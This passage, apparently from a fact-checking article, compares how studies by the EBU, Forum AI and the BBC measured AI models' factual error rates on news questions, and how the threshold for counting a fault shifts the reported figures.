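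Error rates depend just as much on how serious a fault must be to count. The EBU's figure rose from 45 to 81 per cent when it counted minor issues as well as significant ones. Forum AI counted any answer with at least one factual error, so a trivial slip in a long answer could count towards its 36 per cent. The EBU's 20 per cent included only answers with problems that the journalists considered significant.

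The closest thing to a trend so far is the comparison between the BBC's two rounds, though they tested different versions of the products. Full Fact plans to publish further assessments over the next year, which could allow a better comparison if it keeps the same questions, access route and marking rules.
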